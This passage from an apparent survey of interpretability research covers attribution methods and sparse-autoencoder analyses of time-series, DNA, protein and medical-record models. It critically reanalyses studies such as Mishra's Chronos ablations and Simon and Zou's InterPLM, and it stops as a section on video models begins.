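The method takes the derivative at each point on the path, and Re keeps the real part because Fourier components are complex numbers. The model still receives an ordinary time series, reconstructed by T⁻¹, and the scores still add up to the change in the model's output.

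Kechris and colleagues applied this to a network that estimates heart rate from a wrist sensor. In one recording, where the estimate was off by less than one beat per minute, the important frequencies were the heart rate and twice that rate. In another, where it was off by about 27 beats per minute, the important frequencies were unrelated to the heart and probably came from movement. A clinician could use that difference to reject the second estimate. Deleting the top 3 percent of frequencies changed the estimate by 66 beats per minute on average, while deleting the top 3 percent of time points changed it by 10. The comparison is not quite fair, because removing one frequency alters the signal at every moment.

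No single transform was best on every dataset. The Fourier version beat TIMING on the Wafer dataset (0.772 against 0.674) but lost on Freezer (0.252 against 0.409), by Jang and colleagues' measure. The user has to choose the components, and Kechris and colleagues warn that a poor choice can produce a tidy but misleading map.

### A comparison on hospital records

Fan and colleagues compared six methods on hospital data, using models that predicted death, length of stay and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. They trained three models for each task: a recurrent network called StageNet, StageNet with an added attention layer, and a transformer. This gave nine pairs of model and task, six of which had attention. They combined comprehensiveness and sufficiency into one score and counted how often each method beat another.

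| Method | Beat a random ranking | Beat integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-weighted attention | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Integrated gradients | 9 of 9 | – |
| Kernel SHAP | 9 of 9 | 2 of 9 |
| GIM, a gradient method for language models | 7 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| DeepLIFT, which compares activations with a reference | 6 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| LIME | 6 of 9 | 0 of 9 |

The methods differed even more in computing time. Explaining all 137,778 samples in the mortality task would take an estimated 300 hours with Kernel SHAP and 64 with LIME. Integrated gradients was 36 percent faster than LIME, and gradient-weighted attention was about 15 times faster than integrated gradients. Adding attention to StageNet barely changed its accuracy, so Fan and colleagues suggest adding attention as a practical way to make recurrent models easier to explain.

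Their ranking supports integrated gradients as a default and gradient-weighted attention where the model allows it. However, it may not apply to all time series, because the inputs were diagnosis codes and laboratory results, which are far sparser than a heart-rate trace. The models were also weak on some tasks. The transformer predicted length of stay correctly only 24 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for StageNet. Fan and colleagues think the transformer's poor training probably explains why gradient-weighted attention did worse on this task than on others. The comparison did not include learned masks or WindowSHAP.

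### From single hours to segments

Shickel and Rashidi criticized existing methods in 2020 for scoring single time steps rather than whole segments, though alternatives were starting to appear. That year, *timeXplain* (Mujkanovic, Doskoč and colleagues) used SHAP to score slices of time, frequency bands and summary statistics of a series. WindowSHAP has since made scoring segments computationally practical, and TimeX++ discourages gaps in its masks. Even so, *ShapeX* (2025) notes that most methods still perturb individual time steps. The ShapeX method learns characteristic shapes, uses them to divide the series, and computes Shapley values for the resulting segments.

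Grouping the input's cells before computing SHAP values works better than computing a value for every cell and adding them up afterwards. *ShaTS* (2025), on detecting faults in industrial sensors, compares the two and finds that computing every cell's value separately soon becomes too slow for real-time use as the input grows longer.

A segment score still doesn't show which time points within the segment mattered. WindowSHAP divides a window's value equally among its hours, so each hour in a 12-hour window with a value of 0.24 gets 0.02, even if the model responded to one reading. Tests of segment scores often depend on this kind of division. *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (2025) compares eight ways of segmenting a series, but its evaluation measures need a score for every time point, so it has to divide each segment's score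 among its time points first. A segment score also doesn't show whether the segment's level, slope or shape mattered. In *TimeXL*, Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2025) partly address this with a model that matches each segment to similar ones from its training data, which users can inspect.

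## What has been found inside time-series transformers?

Attribution scores highlight readings in the input but do not show what a model computes from them, such as a trend, a daily cycle or a sudden jump. To find out, researchers have begun to use probes, activation patching and sparse autoencoders on time-series transformers. The models range from three-layer classifiers to forecasting models with hundreds of millions of parameters, and the findings do not yet support a single account of how these models work.

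### How Chronos makes a forecast

Chronos, the foundation model that sorts scaled values into bins and treats the bins like words, can forecast series outside its training data with no further training. Its vocabulary of 4,096 symbols consists of 4,094 bins and two special markers. An encoder processes the history as a string of these symbols, and a decoder gives each symbol a probability of coming next. The software samples one symbol from those probabilities, adds it to the string and repeats the step until the forecast is long enough. Running the whole process several times produces a range of possible forecasts.

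The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, measures how far this spread of futures lies from what happened, and lower is better:

CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

Here y is the real value, X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast, and E is the average. Suppose the forecast gives equal chances to heart rates of 110 and 120, and the real value is 118. The average distance from the real value is 5, and the average distance between two draws is also 5, so the score is 5 − 5/2 = 2.5.

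### Removing one feature at a time

In *Dissecting Chronos*, Mishra (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on the largest original Chronos model, which has 710 million parameters, 24 encoder layers and 24 decoder layers. The autoencoders covered six points: the early, middle and final encoder, the middle and final decoder, and the place in the middle decoder where information from the encoder arrives. Each autoencoder represented activations of 1,024 numbers using at most 64 of its 8,192 features at once.

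To label the features, Mishra generated series with known trends, jumps, cycles and noise, and checked which of these properties each feature's activity followed. Only 17.2 percent of the 49,152 features received a label. In the middle encoder, the most common label was an upward jump in level (1,024 features). Only 45 features there followed seasonal cycles, compared with 1,439 in the final encoder layer.

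Mishra then set one feature to zero, rebuilt the activation from the remaining features, passed it through the rest of the model and measured the change in CRPS. The test data came from ETT, a benchmark of readings from electricity substations.

| Place in the encoder | Features tested | Median rise in CRPS | Largest rise | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 64 | 0.95 | 26.32 | 5.12 |
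| Middle | 64 | 1.26 | 38.61 | 6.95 |
| Final | 64 | 2.98 | 11.65 | 2.07 |
| Final, larger run | 200 | 2.37 | 2.44 | 0.03 |

All 392 ablations made the forecast worse, and Mishra concludes that Chronos uses every feature tested. The largest effects occurred in the middle encoder, where labels for jumps were most common, so Mishra also concludes that Chronos depends mainly on detecting abrupt changes on this data.

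### Is the autoencoder's copy to blame?

The larger run is hard to reconcile with the claim that every feature matters. Removing any one of the 200 features it tested did almost the same damage, 2.37 on average with a standard deviation of 0.03, and the damage should vary more than that if the features carry different information.

A simpler explanation is the reconstruction damage known from language models. Mishra compared the original model with one running on the autoencoder's copy minus one feature, so the measured rise has two parts:

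rise in CRPS = damage from the copy + effect of removing the feature

The copy does the same damage whichever feature is missing. If that damage was about 2.37 in the final layer, the features themselves had effects of only a few hundredths. Damage that large would also explain why no ablation ever helped, since it would outweigh any small improvement.

Removing many features together supports the same conclusion. In the larger run, the score went from 3.59 to 3.58 as Mishra removed up to 200 features. In the smaller run, removing 64 improved it from 3.62 to 2.73. These results are the opposite of what redundant features would produce, which is harm only when many are removed together. Mishra suggests that the final layer contains features that are useful for other kinds of data but slightly harmful on ETT. That could explain the improvement, but removing such features one at a time should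 then have helped too.

This is an interpretation of the published numbers, and one more measurement could refute it. Mishra reports neither the score with the complete copy nor how accurate the copy was. Copies can be inaccurate, as with MOMENT, another time-series foundation model, for which *TimeSAE* (unrelated to the attribution method of the same name) reports an R² of 0.79, meaning the copy missed about a fifth of the variation in the activations.

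Some features in the middle encoder probably do matter, because one raised CRPS by 38.61 while the median feature raised it by 1.26, and a constant cannot explain that difference. But these figures come only from the smaller run, which used 256 stretches of data and four sampled futures for each. In the final layer, the largest effect shrank from 11.65 to 2.44 when Mishra used 1,024 stretches and eight futures. Mishra also doesn't say what the feature with the largest effect responds to, so the link to abrupt changes is based on the most common label in its layer.

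The share of features with a label rises from 4.9 percent in the early encoder to 25.8 percent in the middle and 59.8 percent at the end. The share of features that are active at all rises almost in step, from 4.8 to 23.3 to 54.0 percent. Mishra reads the rise in labels as growing richness of meaning, but a feature that never activates cannot track anything in the input, so the low share of labels in the earlier layers may mostly reflect unused dictionary space.

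### Experiments that avoid the problem

Comparing different orders of removing features is one way to cancel out the damage from the copy. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (Yeo, Kang and colleagues, 2026) did this with models that predict death, readmission and long stays from the first 48 hours of intensive care. Removing features in order of importance made the predictions progressively worse, and did more damage than removing them in random order. Both orders use the same autoencoder, so the difference must come from the features.

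Their dictionary has 1,280 features, which they call concepts. Each one combines a small set of clinical variables with up to four time windows of the form

g(t) = exp(−(t − μ)² / 2σ²)

where μ is the centre and σ the width. A window centred on hour 30 with a width of 3 hours gives hour 30 a weight of 1, hour 33 a weight of 0.61 and hour 36 a weight of 0.14. A concept can therefore describe several vital signs over part of a day, which a score for a single reading cannot.

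Yeo and colleagues compared the resulting explanations with attribution methods on five kinds of model, measuring how far predictions moved when they replaced the top-ranked readings. Their explanations scored highest on four of the models. On the fifth, STraTS, their explanations scored 0.016 and the best attribution method scored 0.071, apparently because that model mixes the variables too thoroughly. The scores depended mostly on restricting each concept to a few variables, and removing that restriction lowered them by 58 to 75 percent. The time windows hardly affected the scores and mainly made the concepts readable. Four clinicians rated the plausibility of a sample of 30 concept labels that a language model had written, and their average ratings were between 4.07 and 4.40 out of 5.

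Another way to avoid the copy is to add a direction to the original activation. *Exploring Representations and Interventions in Time Series Foundation Models* (2024) computes directions for trend and seasonality from a model's activations. Adding such a direction turns a flat forecast into one that rises or oscillates. This shows that later layers can use the direction, but not that they normally do.

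### More concepts than dimensions?

Sparse autoencoders are worth using mainly if a network stores more concepts than its activations have dimensions, which is called superposition. Language models seem to do this. In *Superposition Is Not Necessary*, Yıldırım (2026) looked for superposition in PatchTST, a transformer that forecasts from patches of a time series, and found no sign of it.

Yıldırım cut the model down to a single layer with activations of 16 to 128 numbers and trained a separate copy on each of eight standard datasets. Its accuracy was close to the published three-layer version's on most of them, with larger gaps on two. The autoencoders took the feed-forward layer's hidden units as input, and their dictionaries had half, one or four times as many features as there were units. If the units held many overlapping concepts, the largest dictionary should separate more of them and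 preserve the forecasts better.

Dictionary size barely affected forecast error when Yıldırım ran the model on the autoencoders' copies, the measurement missing from the Chronos study. The smallest and largest dictionaries differed by 0.214 percent in forecast error on average. The most convincing case is the short forecast of electricity use. Switching off the feed-forward layer there raised the error by 131 percent, so the forecast depended heavily on that layer. Yet replacing the output of the layer's 256 units with a copy built from a dictionary of only 128 features raised the error by just 3.3 percent, compared with 2.9 percent for a dictionary of 1,024 features.

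The test is weaker on other datasets. The four ETT datasets supply half of the results, and switching off the whole layer never raised the error there by more than 8.3 percent, so even a bad copy could do little harm. The same problem affects another experiment, in which Yıldırım made the most active features five times stronger and the forecasts hardly changed. The abstract's statement that large parts of the biggest dictionaries stayed inactive is true mainly of the traffic data. On the other seven datasets, at most 7 percent of the features were inactive.

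Yıldırım also argues for examining the feed-forward layer because it is twice as wide as the residual stream, so concepts should separate most easily there. But superposition is also less necessary in a wider layer, so its absence there is weak evidence about the residual stream.

The Chronos figures aren't enough to establish that the model uses superposition. If the reported shares apply to the full dictionaries, about 390 features were active in the early encoder, 1,900 in the middle and 4,400 at the end, while the activations have 1,024 dimensions. Only the later two counts exceed the number of dimensions, and an autoencoder can inflate its count by splitting one concept into several features. *Finding the Zeitgeist in Time Series Foundation Models* (Divo, Kraus and colleagues, 2026) also reports features in Chronos-2 that match coherent patterns over time, but readable features can occur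 with or without superposition.

### What the feed-forward layer adds

Yıldırım takes the result as a sign that these forecasting tasks, unlike language, need little complex combination of concepts, which would explain why simple linear models compete so well on them. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers*, object that a network without superposition can still compute nonlinear features.

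Linear probes trained on PatchTST before and after each part of a layer could tell from the start whether a patch rises or falls, with 95 to nearly 100 percent accuracy. They were much less accurate on the patch's variance, roughness and spread of frequencies, at 28 to 55 percent, where guessing gives 25 percent. A small example shows why. The patches (1, −1) and (−1, 1) vary and the patch (0, 0) does not, but any linear formula gives the flat patch the average of the other two patches' scores, so it cannot rank both of them above the flat patch.

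The first feed-forward layer raised accuracy on these three properties by an average of 20.4 percentage points, compared with 6.4 for attention. When Kim and Kim used single readings as tokens, the feed-forward gain fell to 2.3 points, because a single number has no variance. Tokens of two readings were enough to restore the gain. In iTransformer, where each token holds the whole history of one variable, attention added more than the feed-forward layer. So the choice of token affects which part of the network a researcher should examine.

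A PatchTST trained without attention had only 2.0 percent more error than the full model, but switching attention off in the full model after training raised the error by 14.4 percent. On one dataset, attention barely improved the probe results, yet switching it off raised the error by 11.4 percent. Attention may do something there that the probes miss, or the later parts of the model may have adapted to its presence.

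### Patching and removing heads

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-based Time Series Classification* (Kalnāre, Kitharidis and colleagues, 2025) applies activation patching to a small transformer that identifies which of nine speakers pronounced a Japanese vowel, using 12 measurements at each of 25 time steps. The model has three layers of eight attention heads. In one misclassified recording, it gave the right speaker a probability of 0.107. Replacing the first layer's head outputs with those from a correctly classified recording of the same speaker raised this to nearly 1. In a second pair of recordings, the probability rose from 0.185 to 0.855.

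Those results don't pin the effect to one layer, because patching the second or third layer in the first pair worked almost as well, with gains of 0.87 and 0.82. Two recordings of a voice differ at every step, unlike two sentences chosen to differ in one name, so copying a whole layer brings in nearly everything that identifies the speaker. Patching single heads is more informative, but the results were less consistent across pairs. The strongest head in the first pair raised the probability by 0.68, while a different head was strongest in the second pair, with a gain of 0.19.

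The effects also weren't additive. The gains from patching the strongest head one time step at a time summed to 0.43, well short of 0.68. When Kalnāre and colleagues combined the best individual patches, adding the sixth lowered the probability from 0.54 to 0.48. Their diagram of the most important steps and heads is therefore a list of candidates for a circuit. They also trained a sparse autoencoder and found a feature that responded to a recurring waveform from one speaker, but did not test whether the model uses it.

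Larger models contain many parts they can do without. In *Universal Redundancies in Time Series Foundation Models*, Bao, Vattikuti and colleagues (2026) studied five forecasting models and found that the middle layers were the easiest to remove. In TimesFM 2.5, removing 28 percent of the heads and two feed-forward layers raised forecast error by 6.1 percent. In Chronos-Bolt, a faster relative of Chronos, removing the same share of heads and six feed-forward layers raised error by 4.2 percent.

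Forecasting models often copy a stretch of the history into the forecast. In Chronos, Bao and colleagues traced this copying to heads that concentrate their attention on a few past positions. Removing the 32 percent of heads with the most diffuse attention did not stop the copying, but removing one concentrated head could break it. This is the closest anyone has come to identifying a specific mechanism in a forecasting foundation model, though the account is far less detailed than the one for the circuit that identifies indirect objects in GPT-2 small.

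The redundancy does not necessarily contradict Mishra's finding that the most critical features are in the middle of Chronos, because the experiments changed different things. Bao and colleagues deleted what a layer adds to the residual stream and left the rest of the stream in place. Mishra altered the stream, which also includes what earlier layers added. A middle layer can therefore add little even when the stream at that point contains vital information. The data also differed, since Bao and colleagues ran their Chronos ablations on simulated chaotic systems.

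### What would reconcile the results

Chronos and Yıldırım's PatchTST differ in size, training data and how researchers examined them. Size alone is unlikely to explain superposition, because a wider model has more room for the same concepts. Breadth of training data is a more likely explanation, because a model trained on one dataset needs to represent only the patterns in that dataset, while Chronos has to represent patterns from many fields.

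Both ideas can be tested. *Explore the Use of Time Series Foundation Model for Car-Following Behavior Analysis* (2025) lists five versions of Chronos, from 8 million to 710 million parameters. Repeating Yıldırım's comparison of dictionary sizes on all five would show the effect of model size, and training the small PatchTST on Chronos's data would show the effect of the breadth of the training data.

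Yıldırım and Mishra may appear to disagree because they used different methods, and this is the easiest explanation to check first. Yıldırım examined hidden units and Mishra the residual stream, and only Yıldırım measured how the copy affects the forecast. Repeating Mishra's ablations against the complete copy, or subtracting each feature from the original activation, would show how much of the apparent disagreement comes from the models rather than the methods.

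## What has been learned from models of DNA, proteins and medical codes?

Unlike time series, DNA and proteins are made of discrete units, with four letters in DNA and 20 amino acids in proteins, so a researcher can swap one unit for another without inventing a value. Nobody can tell by reading a sequence whether a highlighted G makes sense, but laboratory experiments partly make up for this. A biologist can make the same DNA without the G and measure what happens, so the explanation can be tested against real biology as well as against the model.

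### Changing every letter

DeepBind, the 2015 model of how proteins bind to DNA and RNA, shows the simplest approach. A string of 101 letters has three possible substitutes at each position, or 303 single-letter changes in all. The researcher runs the model f on the original string x and on every changed string, and records

Δ(i, b) = f(x with letter b at position i) − f(x)

A mutation map is a table with a column for each position in the sequence and a row for each letter. Each entry is the change in the predicted binding score when that letter is substituted at that position. If the original sequence scores 0.8, and changing the G at position 57 to an A lowers the score to 0.3, the entry is −0.5. A common summary keeps the largest fall in each column, which marks letters the prediction depends on, and the largest rise, which marks places where a mutation could create or strengthen a binding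 site.

Choosing a replacement is much less of a problem for DNA than for a heart rate, because every substitute is a real letter and such mutations occur in nature. The map therefore also predicts the effects of real mutations. DeepBind's developers drew one for the DNA near LDLR, a gene involved in processing cholesterol, where one inherited mutation stops the protein SP1 from binding. According to The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, the map showed a cluster of mutations that probably affect SP1 binding, and the developers found about a dozen of them in published reports on people with cholesterol problems. These matches are encouraging, but they don't show how often the map gives false positives.

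*QBiC-Pred* describes a stricter test, in which researchers made DNA with every possible single-letter change in the binding sites of six human proteins and measured how strongly the proteins bound to each version. Ordinary linear regression predicted the changes in binding better than DeepBind did, even when both were trained on the same data. A mutation map records exactly how a model responds to each change, so it can still mislead readers about how the protein binds if the model's predictions are wrong.

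Mutation maps also miss redundant sites. If a string contains two copies of a binding site and either is enough, breaking one copy doesn't change the model's prediction, so the map shows both as unimportant. Testing pairs of changes would reveal them, but a 101-letter string has 45,450 such pairs.

### From scores to motifs

DeepLIFT handles backups better by comparing the input with a reference, which for DNA is often a shuffled version of the same string. Shuffling keeps the number of each letter but usually destroys the binding sites. For every unit in the network, DeepLIFT divides the difference in the unit's output by the difference in its input:

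m = Δy / Δz

DeepLIFT uses these ratios in place of gradients as it works backwards from the output to the letters. As with integrated gradients, the letters' scores add up to the difference between the two outputs, but DeepLIFT needs only one backward pass for each reference.

Suppose the model's output is the number of binding sites, capped at 1. The string has two sites and the shuffled reference has none, so Δz is 2, Δy is 1 and each site gets a score of Δy/Δz = 0.5. A mutation map would give both sites zero. The scores still depend on the reference, so a related method, DeepSHAP, averages them over several references.

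TF-MoDISco looks for general rules, which scores for a single string cannot establish. It collects short, high-scoring stretches from thousands of strings, groups those with similar patterns of scores, then aligns and averages the members of each group. The result is a motif, a short pattern that shows which letters matter at each position.

*ChromBPNet* applied this to networks that predict which parts of the genome are open to proteins in a given type of cell. In each of five human cell lines, the scores reduced to between 41 and 60 distinct motifs, including those of proteins that biologists already linked to those cells, such as GATA1 in a line of leukaemia cells. *Cooperativity enables widespread role of low-affinity motifs in chromatin accessibility* trained one network on how open the DNA was and another on where five proteins bound, using the same 154,827 stretches of the mouse genome,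 to check the motifs from one kind of measurement against those from the other.

BPNet is a network that predicts protein binding at each letter of DNA. Its developers used it to study proteins that keep mouse stem cells able to turn into other cell types. The network's scores suggested that one of these proteins, Nanog, prefers sites at intervals of about 10.5 letters, which is one turn of the double helix. They also suggested that some of the proteins help others bind, but not the reverse. The developers used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to change letters in the cells' own DNA, and the resulting changes in binding confirmed this one-way cooperation. *Interpreting regulatory mechanisms of Hippo signaling through a deep learning sequence model* later used BPNet to look for combinations of motifs in another type of mouse stem cell.

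### Matching protein features to a database

Protein language models are transformers that learn by predicting hidden amino acids. Their attention weights often reflect the shape of the folded protein, even though their only input is the amino acid sequence. *From conservation scores to language models* reports that up to 63 percent of the strongest weights connect amino acids that lie close together in space, compared with 1.3 percent expected by chance. It also notes that this pattern doesn't show that the model relies on the structure for its predictions.

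Sparse autoencoders give a more detailed picture. Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, trained them on the smallest version of ESM-2, a protein language model with 8 million parameters and 320 numbers per amino acid in each of its six layers. Each autoencoder had 10,240 features. To find out what the features meant, Simon and Zou compared them with Swiss-Prot, a database in which curators mark the known parts of proteins. They tested 433 concepts, such as binding sites and zinc fingers, using the score

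F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Precision, P, is the share of the amino acids activating the feature that belong to the concept. Recall, R, is normally the share of the concept's amino acids that activate the feature, but this penalises very specific features. One feature activates on two positions in each tyrosine recombinase domain, a region hundreds of amino acids long. Its precision is 1, but its ordinary recall is 0.011, which gives an F1 of about 0.02. Simon and Zou therefore counted a whole domain as found if the feature activated anywhere inside it, which raised the F1 to 1. A high score therefore means that a feature detects a kind of domain, but not that it marks the domain's boundaries.

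Simon and Zou counted a feature or neuron as matching a concept if its F1 score was above 0.5. They found up to 2,548 matching features in a layer, compared with at most 46 matching neurons. There were 32 times as many features as neurons, so the difference in shares is smaller, at about 25 percent of the features and 14 percent of the neurons. The number of different concepts matched is a fairer comparison, and it rose from 15 with neurons to 143 with features.

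Simon and Zou take the gap as strong evidence of superposition, but 143 concepts would fit into 320 dimensions without overlap. The numbers in a transformer's residual stream also don't have to mean anything on their own, so single neurons could match few concepts even if the model represented every concept separately.

Their control experiment is more convincing. They shuffled the model's weights and trained new autoencoders on its activations. None of the resulting features matched a biological concept, although hundreds responded to a single type of amino acid. In language models, by contrast, automatic labels have scored similarly for trained and random networks. Features are less likely to pass the Swiss-Prot comparison by accident, because recognising a binding site requires more than recognising a single amino acid.

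Features from larger models match more of the concepts in the database. *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compared the 8-million-parameter model with a 3-billion-parameter one on 476 concepts, using two autoencoder designs. The small model's features matched 72 concepts with one design and 95 with the other. The large model's features matched 233 concepts (49 percent) with either design.

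Features that match no database entry are hard to judge because the databases are incomplete. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* notes that the main collection of short protein motifs had only about 350 entries in 2025. A feature that seems to activate by mistake may therefore be detecting a motif that the database is missing. Simon and Zou found a protein that strongly activated a feature for the Nudix motif but had no Nudix label in Swiss-Prot, although another database, InterPro, listed the motif for that protein. This shows that features can help fill gaps in a database, but biologists already knew about the motif.

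Researchers increasingly use language models to describe features that no database covers. Simon and Zou had Claude 3.5 Sonnet describe 1,200 features, then use the descriptions to predict how strongly other proteins would activate them. The predictions had a median correlation of 0.72 with the real activations. For a later protein model, ESMC, AI agents described all 16,384 features of one autoencoder. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) reports that the agents assigned 2,984 features to binding sites for other molecules and 1,189 to catalytic function.

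These totals depend on the size of the dictionary, so they are not an inventory of what the model has learned. Biohub's *ESMC SAE Overview* explains that a small dictionary may have one feature for all metal-binding sites, while a larger one has separate features for zinc fingers and calcium-binding loops.

### Testing protein features

Simon and Zou intervened on three features to test whether the model uses them, which matching features to a database cannot show. The three activate on every third amino acid in collagen-like proteins, where glycine repeats at that interval. The researchers raised these features at a single glycine and hid the amino acid three places later. The model then gave glycine a higher probability at the hidden position and, to a lesser degree, at later repeats. Features that respond to glycine in general affected only the position where they were changed. The researchers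 also kept the part of the activation that the autoencoder could not rebuild, which avoids the damage that made the Chronos ablations hard to interpret. The result is good evidence that the model uses the pattern, but glycine repeats are among the simplest patterns in biology.

Deep mutational scanning, the laboratory counterpart of a mutation map, allows a broader test. Researchers make thousands of variants of a protein and measure how well each one works. *Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* compared such measurements with features for concepts such as ATP binding sites. Mutations that weakened one of these features at more positions also reduced the real protein's function more. The autoencoders were not trained on the laboratory measurements, so the features carry information about how proteins work. But they may not identify the cause of the damage,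 because a mutation that ruins the protein's fold could weaken many features at once.

Other studies use features to suggest what to test. Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, present features as a source of hypotheses about biological mechanisms. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* looked for features linked to heat resistance in nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments. Some features pointed to disulfide bonds, which were already known to stabilise these proteins. Others pointed to amino acids that nobody had connected with stability, which remain candidates for testing.

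### A virus feature in Evo 2

*Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) introduced a foundation model trained on 9 trillion letters of DNA, with each letter as a token. The interpretability company Goodfire worked with the model's developers at the Arc Institute to train sparse autoencoders on Evo 2's activations. Goodfire says in *Interpreting Evo 2* (2025) that it concentrated on layer 26 of 32 because the features there looked the most interesting biologically. The autoencoder turns 4,096 activations into 32,768 features.

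To find the features for a concept, the researchers looked for those that were more active in stretches of DNA containing it. They found features for genes, for the boundaries between the coding and non-coding parts of genes, and for the spiral and sheet shapes that parts of a protein fold into. Some of these features also worked on the woolly mammoth genome, which was not in the training data.

The best-known feature, number 19,746, responds to prophages, which are virus genomes that have become part of a bacterium's DNA. It also responds to the snippets of virus DNA that bacteria store between repeated sequences as a defence, a system known as CRISPR. The feature stayed active when the researchers scrambled the letters of those snippets, and they concluded that Evo 2 associates the snippets with viruses rather than just memorising virus sequences. But the scrambled snippets no longer contain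 virus sequences, so the feature may be responding there to the surrounding repeats, in which case virus DNA is only part of what it detects.

*LAMBDA* (Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues, 2026) tested the feature on 80 bacterial genomes with 386 known prophages. The feature identified the prophages cleanly in some genomes but was noisy in others. It averaged 0.636 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, which is a strong result for a feature learned without labelled prophages. A classifier trained on Evo 2's activations scored 0.680, and geNomad, a conventional tool, scored about 0.79. As with language models, a classifier was better than the feature at detecting a known target.

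The true scores may be somewhat higher, because the list of known prophages was incomplete. The models in the benchmark flagged 305 further regions, and a manual review judged 22 of them likely to be viruses. These 22 are promising finds, but the review did not confirm them in the laboratory.

Untrained networks are an important comparison for DNA models too. Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues trained simple classifiers, or probes, to tell virus fragments from bacterial ones using the activations of several models. The score for Nucleotide Transformer was 0.951 with trained weights and 0.583 with random weights. Part of what a probe finds in a DNA model can therefore come from the input rather than from anything the model learned.

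The reference data can also limit what a match means. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Structure in Small Gene Language Models* (2025) compared features of HyenaDNA, a smaller model, with a catalogue of places on human chromosome 14 where the DNA sequence fits a known binding motif. Proteins do not bind at every such place. *Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes* (2026) calls its matches candidates because the researchers used the same data to select the features and to display them.

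### Molecules and patient histories

Chemists can write a molecule as a string, such as CCO for ethanol. Researchers used a learned mask to explain the predictions of SMILES2Vec, an early network for such strings, and Dynamask later applied much the same idea to time series. Chemistry shares the main advantage of DNA, since a chemist can often test an explanation by making the molecule without the highlighted group and measuring its properties.

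By contrast, diagnosis codes have readable names, but nobody can repeat a patient's life with one diagnosis removed. An early study that Shickel and Rashidi describe trained a network on patients' codes and plotted its first-layer weights as a heatmap, which revealed patterns related to chronic disease. RETAIN later calculated each code's contribution to a prediction, but these contributions are exact only if the attention weights are held fixed.

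Researchers now train transformers on whole patient histories. Delphi-2M (2025) learned from about 400,000 people in the UK Biobank, a large health study, and predicts the rates of more than 1,000 diseases from a person's earlier diagnoses. Its developers used Shapley values to trace predictions back to those diagnoses and to show how the influence of a disease changes over the years. They also found that the model had learned biases from its training data. Such biases are a particular risk with medical codes, because a code records that someone made and entered a diagnosis. Patients collect more codes when they see doctors more often, even if they are no sicker. An attribution that correctly identifies an old diagnosis as important may therefore reflect how the health system works rather than anything about the disease.

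### Explaining the model or explaining biology

Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026) turn this into a general objection in *From Observation to Insight*, where they write that interpretability is about "interpreting the *model*, not the *world*". In their clearest example, models trained on the orbits of planets predicted the orbits accurately without learning Newton's laws. A perfect account of such a model would describe a method of prediction that has little to do with gravity.

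A similar case in biology is Geneformer, a transformer that reads a cell's active genes as an ordered list. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) found 82,525 active features across its 18 layers, and 52.4 percent of them matched at least one entry in five databases of gene functions and interactions. But the features contained little information about which genes control others. Posner and colleagues cite related work in which Geneformer's attention reflected which genes tend to be active together, which is correlation, not causation. They conclude that better tools for examining trained models won't solve this, and that training itself has to push models towards real mechanisms.

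The usual reply is that an explanation can suggest a hypothesis, which researchers then test outside the model. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* is a recent attempt to do this. It studies Pleiades, a 7-billion-parameter model that reads DNA fragments from blood, including the chemical marks on them. A classifier built on Pleiades had learned to detect Alzheimer's disease using samples from 81 people. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine varied with fragment length. Goodfire had expected the chemical marks to matter most, because earlier research had linked them to the disease.

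Goodfire then fitted a simple regression without the large model, using the 11 most consistently useful of 2,478 measures of fragment length. In a separate group of 25 people, this regression ranked a random patient above a random healthy person 78 percent of the time. Similar regressions based on the chemical marks alone did so 55 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The test group was so small that the 95 percent confidence interval for the first figure runs from 56 to 95 percent and overlaps heavily with the interval for the second. Goodfire also acknowledges that fragment length may reflect how the samples were collected rather than the disease.

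The reply works best where an experiment can change what the explanation points to, as CRISPR did for BPNet's motifs. Goodfire's test on new patients is weaker because it can show that fragment length predicts Alzheimer's, but not why. Even the successful cases support Posner and colleagues on one point, since the evidence about biology came from the experiment, not the model. Their argument doesn't show that explanations are a poor way to choose experiments. To find out, researchers would have to test candidates that features have already produced, such as the nanobody amino acids and the binding sites that Simon and Zou propose for bacterial enzymes, alongside candidates chosen by simpler methods.

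## How can a video model's decision be traced to places and moments?

A clip of 16 frames, each 112 pixels square, has about 200,000 positions for an attribution method to score. Most methods show the scores as a heatmap over the video, which is much easier to read than scores along a strand of DNA. But where the heatmap is bright, the model may have responded either to how that part of the picture looks or to how it moves, and Hiley and colleagues pointed out in their 2019 review that a heatmap makes the two hard to tell apart.

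Suppose a model labels a clip "putting down a plate". It may have followed the plate down to the worktop, or it may have guessed from the kitchen alone, because in its training clips people holding a plate over a worktop usually put it down. The heatmap could centre on the plate in either case. *Disentangling Where and When* (Vasu, Raffa and Tadepalli, 2026) uses a similar example to show why the difference matters. A model that relies on the plate's appearance may fail when a hand covers the plate, and one that relies on the downward movement may fail when someone lowers a different object. Playing the clip backwards would also distinguish the two models, because the same frames would then show someone picking the plate up.

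Static bias is a video model's tendency to classify an action from scenery or single frames. Between 2017 and 2024, researchers published methods for finding out what video models respond to. These methods are now mostly of historical interest, and many suit only convolutional or recurrent networks, but researchers still face the difficulties they ran into then.

### Heatmaps from the last layer

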